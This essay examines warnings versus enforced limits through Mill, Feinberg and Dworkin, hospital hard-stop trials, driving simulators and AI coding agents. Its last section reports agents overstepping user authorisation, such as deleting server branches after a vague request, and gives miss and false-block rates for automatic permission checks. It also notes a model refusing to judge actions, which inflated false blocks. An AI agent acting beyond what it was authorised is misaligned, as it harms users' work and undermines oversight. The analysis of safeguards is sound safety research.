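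**A warning leaves the choice with the user.** Mill would agree about a plain warning. He thought the law could require a label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because no buyer could want not to know that it is poisonous. But the premise doesn't cover designs between a warning and an enforced limit, and Mill objected to a similar measure, taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to get. He thought such a tax differed from prohibition only in degree, because it is a ban for people who can't afford it and a penalty for everyone else.

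By that reasoning, a soft limit meant to wear the user down needs the same justification as a hard one. Conly also sees the two as continuous, but uses this to argue for prohibition, asking why the state may price people out of smoking but not forbid it. On either view, a confirmation screen that tells users something they did not know is easier to defend than three screens that tell them nothing new.

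### The case for hard limits

The clearest reason to block is that someone else may get hurt. If Autosteer fails at a crossing, it may kill a person in another car who never agreed to the risk. Even Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty does not include a right to impose that risk on others. But the relevant harm is only the extra risk compared with what the driver would otherwise do. People driving by hand also kill bystanders, so this argument depends on evidence that the system is more dangerous than an unaided driver when used outside the conditions it was designed for.

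People who disagree about paternalism can use the same comparison of harms and losses and still reach different answers. If users heed 60% of true warnings and 40% of false ones, blocking with the detector in the worked example is better than warning once the harm of an unsafe use (L) is more than 8.3 times the loss from a false block (B). Suppose L is 12 times B, and a third of that harm falls on other people. Conly would count all of the harm and block. Someone who thinks only harm to others can justify force would count 4 times B, which is too little to justify a block but enough to make a warning worthwhile, even without counting its benefit to the user.

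Another reason is that users often have not really consented. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which protects people from choices that are not properly their own. Hard paternalism would protect competent adults even from fully voluntary choices. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's rule that the state may prevent self-harm only if the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or if a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller at Mill's damaged bridge who speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does and still wants to.

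A required confirmation does the same job in software if the user's answer is a real choice. According to Arneson, Feinberg counted a choice as less than fully voluntary if it rested on a factual mistake or bad reasoning, or if the person made it under pressure, in an unsuitable emotional state or without careful thought. The larger and more irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice had to be. By that standard, the "Yes" that a Tesla owner touches on first enabling Autosteer is weak evidence of a voluntary choice to use it on a farm road six months later. An employee who has approved an AI agent's last 40 requests in a few minutes has probably stopped reading them. If the next one would delete a database, a soft paternalist has good reason to ask for more than another click.

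Dworkin reaches a similar conclusion by asking what restrictions rational people would accept as insurance against their own failings. He thinks they would want protection from decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and from those they make under great stress. For suicide, he suggests an enforced waiting period, perhaps including a meeting with a board, though the person would not need its approval. A chatbot could follow this model by temporarily refusing to tell a distressed user the lethal dose of a drug and putting them in touch with a person.

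His other example is Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Carmakers could similarly let a driver block Autosteer outside highways, with a day's delay before the setting can be undone. The car would enforce a hard limit during the drive, but one the driver had chosen. Later gratitude is a weaker justification for a limit if the person did not consent beforehand. Dworkin relies on it to justify parents restricting their children, and on Arneson's reading, Feinberg rejected it altogether for adults.

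Mill's exceptions for children and for people in no state to reflect are much harder for a chatbot to apply. The passer-by in Mill's bridge example can see that someone is a child, but a chatbot has only the text, and a 12-year-old can write like an adult. Blocking everyone avoids this problem but also restricts competent adults. Mill objected to that kind of policy when he criticised limits on the number of pubs, which he said inconvenienced everyone because some would abuse the facility. Checking users' ages narrows the restriction but reduces their privacy.

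### Whether declining to operate restricts liberty

A maker could reply that nobody has a right to its product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, lacks their consent, and is done solely for their good. It then describes a father who doesn't trust one child with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with the child's liberty or autonomy. A company that never offers steering assistance on farm roads seems to be in much the same position as the father.

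Paternalism requires acting for the user's good, so a company that blocks a use because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity isn't being paternalistic. Users may object to the limit just as strongly, but they would have to argue that it is selfish or badly designed.

Ownership weakens the comparison with the father. If a car steered itself on country roads when it was sold and a software update later stops it, the maker has taken back something the owner paid for. What the maker told the buyer also matters. Tesla's manual names controlled-access highways as the intended use, so an owner could hardly claim that the company had promised self-steering on other roads, but could fairly say that the car used to do it. If the maker announces a limit before the sale, buyers can at least choose something else.

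In the encyclopedia's harder example, a wife hides her sleeping pills from her suicidal husband. The pills are hers, and the entry leaves open whether she limits his liberty. The limit is clearer when a system withholds something that belongs to the user. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that manages a person's brain data. The user has weighed the risks and wants to share the data with a third party, but the system judges the recipient untrustworthy and refuses. The paper treats this as overruling the user and recommends soft paternalism instead, an idea it takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

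The lack of an alternative matters even more than ownership. Mill defended the freedom of sellers on the condition that buyers were equally free to go elsewhere, and he objected to bans on selling poison or alcohol for the buyer's sake. A doctor whose pharmacy accepts only electronic orders can't go elsewhere, and a hard stop in a hospital has harmed patients by delaying their treatment. A blind person in a town with one robotaxi company can't go elsewhere either. If every leading chatbot declined the same question, each company would only be withholding a service, but together they would come close to imposing a ban that no legislature had passed.

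*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, asks who has the standing to judge what is good for people. It names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates but does not choose among them. The paper is concerned with more ambitious systems than a car that checks its map, ones that might resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of long-term well-being. A maker that only restricts its product to tested conditions needs much less authority, because it can point to a test record and does not have to say what a good life is.

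Dependence can also grow over time. The philosopher Philip Brey writes in *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology* (2006) that people keep their autonomy under a few restrictions on what they can do, but that it erodes once machines start to decide their goals.

Brey gives the example of a car that tells its passengers where they want to go. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) considers a future in which people no longer drive and a car might not take anyone anywhere in hazardous weather. Today that would only withhold a service, since the owner could drive by hand. Once nobody can drive, the car's limit would determine whether people can leave the house.

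### Rules built into devices

*Technology Paternalism* (Spiekermann and Pallas, 2006) introduced that term for people's subjection to machines that act on their own. Hofmann's *Technological Paternalism* had used a similar term in medical ethics. Spiekermann and Pallas say technology paternalism differs from ordinary paternalism because the machine acts autonomously and because its coded rules can make it an "absolute" force that nobody can overrule (quoted in Nova, *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, 2008). They hold the engineers, marketers and regulators who choose the rules responsible, and propose that people should generally have the last word, with any exceptions considered very carefully.

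Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, argues that a device's settings can settle a moral question on someone's behalf. In his example, a child falls in front of a self-driving car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve and kill its passenger, Steve. Millar thinks Steve should choose the setting, since his life is at stake, and that an engineer who chooses for him acts paternalistically even if Steve would have chosen the same. But the child's life is also at stake, so this is a poor example of a decision that belongs to the user alone. Millar's argument works better for limits that protect only the passenger.

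Brey describes a US law, briefly in force in the mid-1970s, that required cars not to start unless their occupants had fastened their seat belts. The mechanism sensed weight on each seat, so drivers had to buckle in heavy parcels. It often failed and stopped the engine for no reason. Many drivers had it illegally removed, and others fastened the belts and stuffed them under the seat. Some went to court over their civil liberties, and after the protests the government repealed the law. By Dworkin's measure the restriction was trivial, so the false blocks probably contributed more to the repeal than the objection on principle did.

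The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people much as law does, by determining what they can do. A driver who breaks a posted speed limit because a passenger is bleeding can explain this to a police officer or a court. An engine limiter prevents the driver from speeding before anyone can consider the reason, and an appeal the next day comes too late. Karen Yeung has pointed out that officials can soften an overbroad rule by choosing when to enforce it, which an automatic barrier cannot do. Jonathan Zittrain warned of near-perfect enforcement through devices that their makers still control after the sale. Roger Brownsword raises the moral concern that making wrongdoing impossible removes people's chance to choose to do right.

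One decent reply is that enforcement by design can be gentler than law. According to the review of Conly's book, the state may not be entitled to punish people for imprudence, since they have wronged nobody, but a car that won't start without seat belts avoids this problem. The driver gets no fine or criminal record. Another reply is that software can take account of far more than a weight sensor could. A language model can consider a user's stated reason, though it will also respond to invented ones.

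The most promising reply is to let users override a limit but record their reason. Mill proposed something very similar for sales of poison. He thought that requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible, so he suggested that the seller instead keep a register of the time, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. This would barely inconvenience honest buyers while making it hard for a poisoner to escape detection.

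A logged override also moves enforcement from before the act to after it. That only helps if someone reads the log, can identify the user and can still do something about the harm. It would do little to stop an anonymous attacker or a person planning suicide. It also reduces privacy. Tangens (2021), in *Technology Paternalism*, a speech for a German privacy campaign, objects both to devices that allow no exceptions and to devices that report on their users. A logged override allows exceptions, but only by reporting on the people who use them.

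Dworkin's closing principles favour the override wherever it works. He would require society to adopt the least restrictive way of reaching its aim, even at great expense, and would put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. He writes that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. In the cost model, this would set B at twice L, and a hard limit would fail in most of the worked examples. But Dworkin was writing about laws backed by penalties. Losing Autosteer on a farm road restricts a driver much less, so makers need not adopt his ratio.

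### A driver fleeing a wildfire

Suppose a fire is approaching a village at night and the only way out is a forest road outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). If the limit applies only to Autosteer, it hardly matters, because the driver can steer by hand, which is probably wiser in thick smoke.

The case becomes hard if the car has no steering wheel or the passenger can't drive. The car's map shows that the road is outside the ODD, but the system has no information about the fire. Mill's point about motive is strongest here, because only the passenger knows why the risk is worth taking. The usual reason for a block also no longer applies, since staying in the village is more dangerous than taking the road.

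How much weight such a case should have depends on how rare it is. Suppose that cars decline 100,000 trips on roads like this one, that each trip would have added a one-in-a-million chance of a death, and that one of the passengers is fleeing a fire and has a 30% chance of dying if the car stays put. The hard limit prevents 0.1 deaths on average and causes 0.3. If only one declined trip in 10 million is an escape, the limit still prevents 0.1 deaths per 100,000 declined trips but causes 0.003. The deaths prevented and caused are equal when about one declined trip in 300,000 is an escape.

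If an override were added and a tenth of the other passengers invented an emergency to use it, their trips would cause about 0.01 deaths, but the person fleeing the fire would get away. The override would then be better than the hard limit as long as more than about one in three million declined trips is a real escape. These figures are invented and ignore the risk of the escape itself, but they show that a limit can prevent harm on nearly every trip it affects and still do more harm than good.

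The risk of harm to others can count for or against enforcement. A car that drives badly in smoke may hit people fleeing on foot if it keeps going, but if it enforces its limit by stopping halfway along the only road out, it may trap everyone behind it.

An override also cannot give a car abilities it lacks. A passenger might reasonably accept a much higher risk of a crash, but permission doesn't help if the car can't find the edge of the road. The maker would have to build and test an emergency mode, perhaps one that follows the vehicle ahead at 15 mph, which would in effect extend the conditions the car is designed to handle to include escapes.

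The override must also be quick. It is reasonable to ask a doctor at a desk to type an explanation, but a passenger fleeing a fire should be able to leave first and explain afterwards. If the maker's staff have to approve the request remotely and the fire has destroyed the phone network, the passenger cannot override the limit at all.

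## Controlled trials in hospitals and driving simulators

Several hospitals have tested requiring doctors to explain a risky order, or telephone someone, before it can go through. Prescribing software suits such tests because programmers can present the same rule as a message or a barrier, and the software records what the clinician does next. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* describes how health administrators built one state law into their software. Their options included passive messages, soft stops that a prescriber could close, hard stops that required a response, and default prescriptions of three, five or seven days. A hospital can also randomly assign its clinicians to different versions, so that differences in behaviour come from the design rather than the people.

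### A block on prescribing two drugs together

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. Patients who take it with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, are more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions "shown to matter".

Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a block on the combination. They randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians (doctors still in training), into two groups. In one group, a pop-up told anyone ordering the second drug that the software could not process the order. The other group kept the hospitals' usual safeguard, a telephone call from a pharmacist recommending against the combination.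 The trial therefore compared a block with advice from a person, which one might expect to work better than an on-screen message.

Clinicians could get past the block in two ways, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*. They could enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. For any other purpose, they had to bypass the software and call the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the override was deliberately inconvenient. For most orders, the block worked as a hard limit that only a pharmacist could lift.

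The researchers analysed 342 alerts over six months. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the blocked group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The adjusted odds of reordering were about an eighth as high with the block (95% confidence interval roughly a twentieth to a third). Clinicians still reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 blocks, and in 78 of those cases it was warfarin.

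The researchers stopped the trial about a month early because four patients in the blocked group had not received a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The risk was foreseeable, and the trial's registry entry at MedPath lists delayed antibiotic treatment and accidental interruption of warfarin among the outcomes to check.

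Strom thought the prescribers probably got distracted and never made the call. The block left a busy trainee with an unfinished task and a patient without a drug, whereas a distracted clinician who clicks past a warning gives the patient both drugs. Designers of a block therefore have to decide what happens if the user does nothing more. Here the software could perhaps have sent the blocked order to the pharmacist, so that treatment did not depend on a trainee remembering to phone. The on-screen exception covered only the prevention of one kind of pneumonia, so a clinician treating an existing infection had to phone.

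The main measure made the block look better than it was. It counted not reordering the drug within ten minutes as a desired response, so it would have included a delay caused by a clinician who meant to call the pharmacist and forgot. The measure may also have been unfair to the control group, because a pharmacist's call that changed a prescription half an hour later would have come too late to count.

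Whether the ethics board was right to be worried depends on how harmful a delay in treatment is compared with letting the drug combination through. If the blocked group had responded like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have had the desired result. The block stopped roughly 85 more orders than that, and it delayed treatment for four patients. Taken at face value, those figures favour the block unless one delay is on average more than 21 times as bad as letting one combination through. That is quite possible, because most patients who take both drugs do not bleed seriously. If one stopped order in a hundred would have led to a serious bleed (an invented rate), the block prevented about one. In an editorial on the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital judged that the patients waiting for the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the combination,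 because the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections.

Some of the other stopped orders may have been acceptable too. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The hospitals went back to the pharmacist's call. Strom thought a simpler process could reduce the delays. The trial seems to be stronger evidence against the override process it tested than against blocking the combination.

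The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

### Asking the prescriber for a reason

The same group ran another trial at the same hospitals, starting a week earlier. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested alerts about prescribing warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. This combination also raises the risk of bleeding. The control group saw a commercial alert that needed no response. The other group saw a new alert that, according to the registry entry at Veeva, made prescribers pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it.

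The new alert did no better than the old one. Prescribers gave up the order after 114 of 464 new alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 old ones (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate orders was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), which leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction but rules out one close to that of the block in the other trial. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the drug pairs differ and prescribers may have taken the antibiotic interaction more seriously. Still, prompting prescribers for a reason is apparently much closer in effect to a warning than to a block.

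This is evidence against the idea that making people explain themselves will make them reconsider. It is weaker evidence against recording reasons for later review, as Mill suggested for sales of poison, because a reviewer could still find the one doctor in a hundred whose reasons make no sense.

The trial also shows why the definition of "hard stop" matters. In the North Carolina paper, the term covers any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing, which would include the NSAID alert. Other researchers use it only for alerts that stop the action altogether or need someone else's permission to override. A hospital that installs one kind because the other succeeded in a study could easily get worse results.

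### Alert fatigue

Clinicians call habituation to alerts "alert fatigue". American Medical News (2009) reported on a study of nearly 2,900 prescribers in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, mostly outside hospitals. Their software warned them of possible drug interactions almost 230,000 times, or about 80 times each, and they overrode 90% of the warnings. Saul Weingart, who co-wrote the study, said that the systems were "actually torturing" doctors.

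A high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. If nine warnings in ten concern harmless combinations, a perfectly attentive doctor would override 90% of the warnings. In the article carried by International Business Times, Strom told Reuters Health that very few of the millions of possible drug interactions have proved clinically important, and that prescribers who see all these alerts become "alert sick". They may then dismiss the important warning along with the rest.

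The obvious remedy is to send fewer alerts. Turning the same alerts into blocks would make doctors notice them, but each false alarm would then require a telephone call or delay a drug. At 80 interruptions per prescriber, doctors would soon find this unbearable. Strom advised hospitals to use such blocks extremely sparingly, and only where there is no alternative.

### What reviews of hard stops found

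Powers and colleagues at Yale (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, which they defined as alerts that prevent an action or require a third party to override them. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most of the studies that tested for improvement found it. For example, different hospitals reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary MRI scans for lower back pain.

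Such results compare a hard stop with the hospital's previous practice, so they do not show that a warning would have done worse. Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, which clinicians could override by acknowledging the alert and giving a reason. Hard stops did better in three of them. Only one of the four measured an effect on the delivery of care, the cost of duplicate laboratory tests, and none compared how often each design harmed patients. These studies are decent evidence that hard stops change what clinicians do, but they provide almost no evidence about which design is safer.

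The exception concerned orders to keep a patient in physical restraints, which doctors must renew. Both kinds of alert led to more renewals than no alert, but they did not differ in the number of orders or in how long renewals took. One likely reason is that the alert reminded clinicians of a task they had forgotten and did not want to avoid. Nearly everyone heeds that kind of warning, so blocking the user adds little.

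The review also found workarounds. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, a hospital made clinicians record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they avoided the template because of the hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for the block. In a third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced inaccurate or contradictory records. A false record is arguably worse than an ignored warning, because the next clinician may rely on it.

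Acceptance of hard stops was better where hospitals had involved users, revised the design several times and responded quickly to complaints. Researchers in one study attributed the acceptance to how rarely the hard stops appeared. In *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit organisation, similarly recommends that hospitals include doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops.

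Newer reviews have not filled the gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review from 2025, covers 69 studies, of which only 13 were randomised trials. Only two of those trials concealed which group the next participant would join, a standard protection against bias. The other 56 studies compared periods before and after a change, and only 12 of them allowed for seasonal effects. Another review from 2025, *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, covers attempts to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments. Of its 28 studies of alerts, 12 had favourable results.

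### Orders that are almost never right

Blocks work best for orders that hardly any patient needs. Strom's example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Duplicate laboratory tests are a less serious example. *Reducing Duplicate Testing* (Tuttle, Stagno and colleagues, 2015) compared a hard stop, which made doctors telephone the laboratory and justify the repeat, with an alert that they could bypass without giving a reason. The hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time and saved $16.08 per use, while the alert was effective 42.6% of the time and saved $3.52.

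The hard stop and the alert were probably not compared under quite the same conditions. The hard stop saved about $17 per test prevented and the alert about $8, which suggests that they were stopping different tests. Gary Procop, a co-author, told Today's Hospitalist, in *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, that the Cleveland Clinic used only soft stops in its regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice. Those practitioners may have responded differently from the main hospital's doctors. But the gap between their results is large. The block caused little trouble because the software can look up whether someone has already ordered the test that day, and a doctor with an unusual case loses only the time for a phone call. For one bowel infection, the clinic planned to extend the block to seven days after a positive result, because repeating the test in that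 time has no value.

"Smart" infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a vein at a set rate, use both warnings and enforced limits. Each pump stores a soft and a hard dose limit for each drug. If a nurse enters a dose above the soft limit, the pump shows a warning and the nurse can confirm the dose. Above the hard limit, the pump does not start until the nurse changes the entry. If a drug's usual maximum is 10 units an hour but a few very ill patients need 15, a hospital could set the soft limit at 10 and the hard limit at 25. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5 then has to correct the entry, while a nurse giving 15 to a very ill patient only has to confirm the dose.

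The arrangement suits the cost model, since a dose far above the usual range is both more likely to be a mistake and more harmful if it is one. But the pump checks only a number, so it does not detect a dose of 8 for a patient who should get 2, or the right dose of the wrong drug. On many pumps, a nurse can also run an infusion without selecting the drug from the stored list, which removes both limits. Hard limits that are too tight give nurses a reason to skip the list.

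### Braking for drivers and stopping them from steering

In the hospital trials, the system blocked an action the clinician was trying to take. Driving simulators let researchers compare this with a system that takes an action the driver has failed to take, and stage near-collisions without hurting anyone. Toshiyuki Inagaki and colleagues at the University of Tsukuba in Japan ran a series of such experiments, the practical counterpart of the probability model for braking and lane changes.

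Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, describe the two scenarios. In the first, the driver is behind a slow car and wants to overtake. When a very fast car in the next lane has almost gone past, the driver starts to steer into that lane without noticing a second car behind it. The computer either makes the steering wheel harder to turn or prevents the driver from turning it. In the second, the driver is still looking for a gap and keeps glancing at the mirror. The computer treats these glances as a sign of inattention to the road ahead and prepares the emergency brake. If the slow car then brakes sharply, the computer sounds a warning and brakes at the same time.

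*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared an audible warning, automatic action and no support in a driving simulator whose cabin moves with the simulated car. Both kinds of support helped prevent accidents. Inagaki and Sheridan, reviewing this experiment and a later one, add that warnings were not effective enough when drivers disregarded them. As stated, this is nearly true by definition, since a warning that nobody acts on cannot prevent an accident.

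The reasons drivers disregarded warnings are more informative. According to Inagaki, a driver may disregard a warning because of a "reasonable" but wrong interpretation. In the overtaking scenario, someone who hears an alarm just as the first fast car goes by could easily assume it was about that car and steer out in front of the second. This driver is paying attention and understands that the alarm concerns traffic behind, so a louder alarm would not help, but one that showed where the danger was might.

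*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared warnings with a soft limit, meaning automatic control that the driver could override. Warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe. The soft limit was effective, but drivers who misjudged an uncertain situation could weaken it. For example, a driver who believes the road is clear may mistake a stiff steering wheel for a fault and push through it.

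Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept a hard limit on changing lanes, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it prohibit what they want to do. The experiments fit about as well with the explanation that drivers may resist an intervention when they cannot see the reason for it. Inagaki and Itoh found in their first tests that people did not always appreciate an intervention when they failed to understand its purpose, even though accidents had fallen greatly. Drivers can see why their car brakes behind another that is slowing down, but the lane-change scenario is designed so that they have not seen the approaching car when the wheel will not turn. A correct block therefore feels the same to them as a mistaken one.

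The two explanations lead to different designs. If people mainly dislike being stopped, the maker has to let them override the limit or accept that they will resent it. If they mainly dislike not knowing why they were stopped, the maker could keep the hard limit and show the approaching vehicle on a screen or in the mirror. The 2007 experiment somewhat supports the second explanation, since participants accepted automatic intervention as long as it could not surprise them.

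The experiments probably made the hard limit look better than it would in practice, because the researchers assumed a computer that never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Participants were therefore never wrongly blocked, yet some still resisted. In a real car, the system would sometimes stop drivers from moving into an empty lane.

### Rare harms and slow changes in behaviour

These trials are good at measuring immediate behaviour, such as whether a doctor drops an order or a driver brakes. They can also reveal harms that are fairly common and appear quickly. In the antibiotic trial, the researchers found four delays among 194 alerts (about 2%) because they were looking for them.

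Rarer harms are much harder to detect. Suppose that 2% of patients bled seriously after an alert under the usual safeguard, and that a block halved this rate. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 2,300 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two Philadelphia hospitals had 342 alerts in six months, so they would have needed nearly seven years to fill both groups. No simulator experiment could be large enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, which may happen once in many millions of miles. Researchers can count simulated collisions instead, but they stage so many near-collisions in one session that participants may well be more alert than they are in everyday driving.

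Larger hospital trials may be feasible. Smith and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot in which the software assigned prescribers to a group when an alert fired, and they see it as groundwork for large randomised studies of medication alerts. In Strom's trial, most of the 1,981 clinicians cannot have triggered an alert, because there were far fewer alerts than clinicians.

The trials may also have been too short to show how people adapt. The antibiotic trial lasted six months and the NSAID trial sixteen months, which is long enough for some habits to form but perhaps not for a hospital to change how it works. After two years of a nearly hard stop, trainees might have learned to call the pharmacist first, which would have prevented the delays, or just as easily to enter "pneumonia prevention" for every patient, which would have made the block useless. Drivers in a simulator have even less time to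 learn that the car usually intervenes and to start relying on it instead of checking their mirrors.

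## Experiments and usage data on AI agents

In the hospital trials, a clinician chose the action and the software could flag a problem, whereas an AI agent chooses each command, message or payment itself and the user may get a chance to object. A maker can require the agent to get the user's approval before each action, confine it to a restricted environment, add an automatic check that blocks risky actions, or let it run. Blocking an agent is rarely paternalistic, because the user can usually still take the blocked action by hand.

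### An order to clean up old branches

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and copies can exist on the developer's machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

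| Design | What happens to the branches on the server |
|---|---|
| Ask before each action | The agent shows the command and waits. The branches survive only if the user notices that the command reaches the server. |
| Restricted environment | The command fails because the environment has no network access. |
| Automatic check | A second model compares the command with the request and blocks it, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. |
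| Let it run | The agent deletes them. |

Like a missing access right, a sandbox (a restricted environment) needs no detector but also blocks deletions that the user wanted. Anthropic adds that developers have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks needing the network break the isolation. Agent makers therefore tend to combine designs. In OpenAI's coding agent *Codex*, the operating system confines the agent, typically to the current project, and network access is off by default. A separate policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask.

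### What 1,053 testers approved

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that compared asking users for approval with auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

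The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped six that the check would have allowed. On these figures, requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the decline, as it is for browser warnings, but it can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may not have understood the command, while others may have trusted the agent or not cared because the code wasn't theirs.

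That last possibility makes it hard to apply the 13.6% figure to real work. A developer whose own database is at risk probably reads more carefully, but how much more is unclear. The comparison also did not measure how often safe commands were blocked. Each tester faced one dangerous command, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in its announcement that auto mode would become the default.

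### How often automatic checks are wrong

Anthropic had published the check's error rates in March. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

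The check has two stages, and the results show a trade-off between false blocks and missed overreach. The first stage, a fast filter set to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the filter flagged. Adding it cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

A false block does much less harm here than it did in the antibiotic trial. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way, so the loss is often a single retry. If one action in 1,000 went too far (an invented rate), then out of 10,000 actions the check would stop about eight of the ten bad ones and block 40 good ones. That is about five good actions blocked for each bad one stopped, and five retries do far less harm than deleting a colleague's work.

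In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the history on the server.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger, independent test. It tested Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese agent Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, including branch clean-up. The products' automatic checks approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. The checks were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

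The checks often lacked the information needed to identify out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that the user may delete only their own files. The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the statement | Authorised actions blocked, without and with the statement |
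|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

When the agents reran the whole tasks with the statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. An instruction such as "delete only my local branches" may therefore improve safety more than any check. Beno's clearer rules similarly reduced both kinds of error. However, Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, and few users will describe their wishes so completely.

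The same study shows why a detection rate means little without a false-block rate. When the researchers gave Claude Code's check a stronger model, its misses fell from ten out of 24 to one. But the stronger model refused to judge any of the 197 actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

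OpenAI's own figures for Codex are far better. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but a separate reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask in three. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached.

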